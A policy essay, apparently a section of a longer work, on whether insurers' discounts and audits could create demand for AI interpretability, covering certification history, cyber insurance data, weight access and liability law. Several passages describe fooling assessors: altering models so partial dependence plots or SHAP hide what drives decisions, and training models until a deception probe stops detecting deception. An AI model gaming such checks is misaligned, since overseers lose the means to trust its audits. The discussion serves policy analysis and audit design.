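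In these cases, insurers could ask for specific precautions they had reason to think would prevent losses. Nobody has yet shown which findings about a network's internals predict fewer insurance claims. An insurer could still offer a discount for an interpretability audit, but it would be guessing at the right size.

Private tests can become nearly compulsory, as those of Underwriters Laboratories did. No general law required manufacturers to follow its standards, but insurers, shops and wholesalers began to look for its mark on electrical goods. Building codes later required certain products to be certified by an approved organisation such as Underwriters Laboratories.

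In 1996, Underwriters Laboratories introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous electrical sparks, and the US electrical code required the devices from 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failures fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though these figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the devices.

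A similar certificate for AI would need updating much more often. An electrical device that passes a test usually stays the same after someone buys it, but a developer may replace an agent's model within weeks.

### Safer customers or fewer losses?

An insurer may pay fewer claims than its competitors because it made its customers safer or because it chose safer customers. If one insurer takes the 50 safest of 100 companies and a competitor takes the other 50, the first insurer will pay fewer claims, but the 100 companies will have as many losses as before.

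This distinction matters in the dispute over cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues report that the most successful quarter of US cyber insurers spend about 29% of their premiums on claims and related legal costs, well below the market average. During a surge in ransomware attacks in 2020, the gap in this share between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. They argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such large differences, and that careful selection of customers, required security measures and advice on preventing losses must also contribute. But their figures don't separate the effect of selection from that of prevention.

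They also cite a survey of German businesses published by Allianz Commercial, which sells cyber insurance. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured companies and by 250% in the economy as a whole. This is better evidence of prevention because it compares changes in losses over time instead of their level. But the companies that bought insurance may already have been improving their security.

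Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurance improves security. One reason is that criminals may demand larger ransoms, or attack more often, if they expect an insurer to pay. Fraudsters might similarly prefer to target a refund company they know is insured.

The record in anaesthesia is more encouraging. Malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up a project that used past claims to develop safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Insurers couldn't have produced a fall across the whole profession just by choosing safer customers. Better equipment and training would have lowered deaths even without the insurers, but Trout and colleagues say experts widely regard the project as a major cause.

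Insurers could test whether discounts for interpretability reduce losses by offering them to a randomly chosen half of similar customers. If they compared all the customers in each half, including those who turned down the audit, a difference in losses couldn't be due to safer customers choosing to be audited. Severe failures would be too rare to compare in most trials, but insurers could count near misses and defects that customers repaired.

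### Would more companies use AI?

The 60% figure that gives Amodei's argument about adoption some support comes from a survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026), the figure refers specifically to chief executives. BCG surveyed 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives.

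The same survey suggests that worries about errors didn't stop companies from investing. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* reports that companies had been spending 0.8% of their revenue on AI and planned to spend about 1.7% in 2026. Chief executives may also slow AI adoption for other reasons. In another BCG survey, of 351 chief executives and 274 board members, 61% of the chief executives said their boards were rushing AI adoption.

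The Geneva Association's *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025) surveyed 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions in the world's six largest insurance markets. More than 90% said they wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it, according to Risk & Insurance's *Businesses Want to Insure Against AI Risks as Adoption Soars* (2025).

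However, the survey covered businesses that already used generative AI, so it can't show that a lack of insurance had stopped them from adopting it. Saying you would pay more is also easier than paying. If the refund company spends $2 million a year on insurance, 10% more is $200,000. That would buy cover for its agent if p were 1 in 100 million, but not if it were 1 in 10 million.

These findings don't show whether insurance, proof of reliability or clearer law would have changed the companies' decisions. The refund agent example suggests that a discount alone rarely would. If staff would otherwise handle each request for $5, the agent saves $5 million a year, not counting the cost of running it. After paying a premium of $965,250, the company is still about $4 million ahead, so it would use the agent with or without a 25% discount. The discount would change the decision only for a company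 whose savings were between about $724,000 and $965,000.

Evidence about p could matter much more. If p might be as high as 1 in 1 million, the premium could be nearly $9 million, and the company would keep its staff instead of using the agent. Evidence that ruled out a p that high would make the agent worth using.

Insurance probably matters most when a customer or lender requires it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, and some construction projects stopped because their bank loans required that cover. If large customers or lenders began to require AI insurance, a company without evidence about its systems might lose business. Clearer law would also help, for example by establishing whether a bank may use an AI system that can't explain its decisions.

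The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that insurers' role in building trust in AI could be worth about $200 billion to the US economy over ten years. To get this figure, it took the International Monetary Fund's forecast of AI's benefits and raised a score for how prepared the country is from 0.71 in a pessimistic case to 0.79 in an optimistic one. It assumed that insurance could account for the difference, so the estimate isn't evidence that insurance would increase adoption.

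### Explanations made to please assessors

If a good explanation is worth $241,000 a year, some companies will try to produce one without making the system safer. Huang and Hooker, writing for the Wharton business school, describe how companies can do this with partial dependence plots, a common way of explaining a model's predictions. Their example is about models that car insurers use to predict claims, but other companies could do the same.

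To show how a model treats age, the plot puts each age in turn into every customer's record and averages the predictions. This creates customers who hardly exist, such as young people with decades of driving experience. Suppose half of the real customers are young with little experience and the other half are older with long experience. A company could alter its model as follows:

| Customer | Do they exist? | Original prediction | Altered prediction |
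| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, little experience | Yes | 10% | 10% |
| Young, long experience | Almost never | 10% | 4% |
| Older, little experience | Rarely | 4% | 10% |
| Older, long experience | Yes | 4% | 4% |

For the original model, the plot shows an average prediction of 10% for young people and 4% for older people. For the altered model, it shows 7% for both, so age seems not to matter. But the two models make the same predictions for nearly all real customers. Huang and Hooker call this "interpretability arbitrage". They recommend that companies also check the model's decisions on groups of real customers.

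Sengupta and colleagues point to a similar weakness in SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. A company can make SHAP credit harmless inputs while the model bases its decisions on sensitive ones.

Partial dependence plots and SHAP don't trace the computation inside a network, so these examples don't show that mechanistic interpretability is equally easy to fool. But developers would have the same incentive to fool it. If insurers gave a discount whenever a certain probe detected no deception, developers might train models until the probe stopped detecting it, whether or not the models had become more honest.

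An insurer could make this harder by varying its methods and not announcing them in advance. It could also ask for evidence that can't be strengthened by a false explanation. In Gross and colleagues' compact proofs, a wrong explanation can only lower the certified accuracy, but these proofs work only on very small networks.

Even an honest attempt to make a system easier to explain can reduce its accuracy. In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, Kenny and Shah (2024) made a small language model judge fault in car accidents using human-defined concepts, such as whether a driver had tried to avoid the collision. Its accuracy fell from about 69% to 61%. On a second task, classifying beer reviews, it fell from 84% to 77%, making the average drop 7.34 percentage points.

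Other versions of the model lost less accuracy, and one did slightly better than the original on beer reviews, but they were worse at recognising the human concepts. The experiment used a much older and smaller model than today's agents, so the loss of accuracy may be different for them. But a small loss is enough to cancel a discount. At $50 per error, $241,000 pays for about 4,800 extra errors, or less than half a percentage point of the refund agent's accuracy.

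### Less care and fewer questions

A certificate could also make a company less careful. Suppose the refund company pays staff $100,000 a year to review large refunds, and this lowers p from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. The review prevents $500,000 in expected losses, so an uninsured company would keep it. A fully insured company would save $100,000 by dropping the review, and its insurer's expected payments would rise by $500,000.

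If the company bears 20% of each severe loss, the review saves it $100,000 a year, which is exactly what the review costs. The insurer therefore has to make the company bear more than 20% of each severe loss, or make the review a condition of the policy. The insurer would also need to check that the company hadn't given the agent new powers after getting its certificate.

Insurers may be reluctant to impose such conditions, because customers can go to a competitor that asks for less. Trout and colleagues say this happened in cyber insurance. They argue that if reinsurers and regulators had pressed insurers to agree on minimum requirements sooner, more companies would have adopted basic security measures before the ransomware surge, and premiums might not have risen so abruptly afterwards.

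A less demanding insurer can also look successful for a while. If it has ten customers like the refund company, each with a p of 1 in 10 million, it expects one severe failure a year but has a 37% chance of having none. By the time the claims show that its standards are too low, its competitors may have lowered theirs.

Even insurers with high standards might not encourage interpretability, because a company will look for the cheapest way to get its discount. The refund company could instead cap the agent's payments with a few lines of code, or run 30 million tests for $300,000. Trout and colleagues recommend discounts for systems such as CaMeL, which limits the damage from hidden instructions without explaining the network.

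Lower premiums would mainly encourage the cheapest ways to reduce expected claims. That isn't a failure of insurance if those methods prevent the losses, but interpretability would benefit only where it found dangers that tests and simple controls missed. Until it did, interpretability research would need other funding, because an insurer has little reason to pay for years of work that its competitors could use.

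### Access to the weights

An insurer can't give a discount for an internal examination unless someone lets its auditors in. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access:

- With **black-box access**, auditors can only send inputs to the model and look at its outputs.
- With **white-box access**, they can also examine its weights and activations, which lets them search for failures more effectively, interpret the model more thoroughly and retrain it as a test.
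- With **outside-the-box access**, they can see how the developer built and tested it, including the training data and the results of internal tests.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a system and observing its outputs, and that auditors should disclose what access they had. Disclosure would help an insurer, which might otherwise give the same credit for a week of querying the model as for a month of examining its weights.

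Trout and colleagues, who include Casper, say insurers should generally offer meaningfully lower premiums for deeper access. But the refund company can't accept this offer if another company owns the model. As the deployer, the refund company would get the discount, while the developer would pay for the access and risk a leak. Competitors could use stolen weights to get a product that was very expensive to develop, and criminals could remove the model's safeguards.

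Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal ways to reduce these risks. For example, a developer could let auditors run their analyses through a restricted connection that prevents them from copying the weights, or have them work at a secure site under a confidentiality agreement. Sengupta and colleagues propose giving each kind of auditor only the access its role requires.

These precautions could make an audit slower and more expensive, and the developer would still control the equipment. The insurer would need a way to confirm that the auditors had examined the same version of the model that its customers were using. A large insurer or a group of insurers could probably negotiate this more easily than a single deployer.

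### Liability and the incentive not to look

The demand for evidence also depends on when the law makes a company pay. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, so it has a strong reason to look for hidden defects. Under negligence rules, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If reasonable care would not have revealed a defect, the injured customers may bear the loss, and the company has less reason to look for it.

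American courts often assess negligence with the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose an internal audit of the refund agent costs $100,000 and would prevent an average of $300,000 in harm to customers. A court might find that the company should have paid for it. If the audit found so few defects that it would prevent only $40,000 in harm, skipping it would be reasonable. As interpretability tools improve, companies could therefore acquire a legal duty to use them.

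But an audit also produces evidence that customers could use in court. Trout and colleagues warn that companies and insurers sometimes favor lawyers over safety engineers and suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They say this has happened in cyber insurance. A developer might avoid an audit so that it could later say it didn't know, for example, that its model trusted anyone who claimed to be staff. If auditors found that problem, the developer would have to fix it or risk having the report read out at a trial.

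Lawmakers could offset this by giving some legal protection to companies that pass an audit. Trout and colleagues describe proposals in which governments would license private organisations to verify AI products, and courts would presume that the maker of an approved product had taken reasonable care. Each organisation would write its own standard, so the proposals themselves don't require anyone to examine a model's internals. If two organisations offered the same protection and only one asked for access to the weights, most developers would presumably choose the other.

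The protection could also weaken the case for insurance. Trout and colleagues regard blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate as a crude substitute for liability insurance. A developer with full immunity would no longer pay for the harm its model caused, so it would have no financial reason to learn more about p than the certificate required.

Trout and colleagues would instead require companies to report severe incidents, make it easy to report other incidents anonymously, and change the rules on what courts can make companies disclose, so that companies aren't worse off for investigating. If courts can't see what auditors found inside the refund agent, its developer has less reason to avoid an audit, but a customer who lost money may be unable to prove why.
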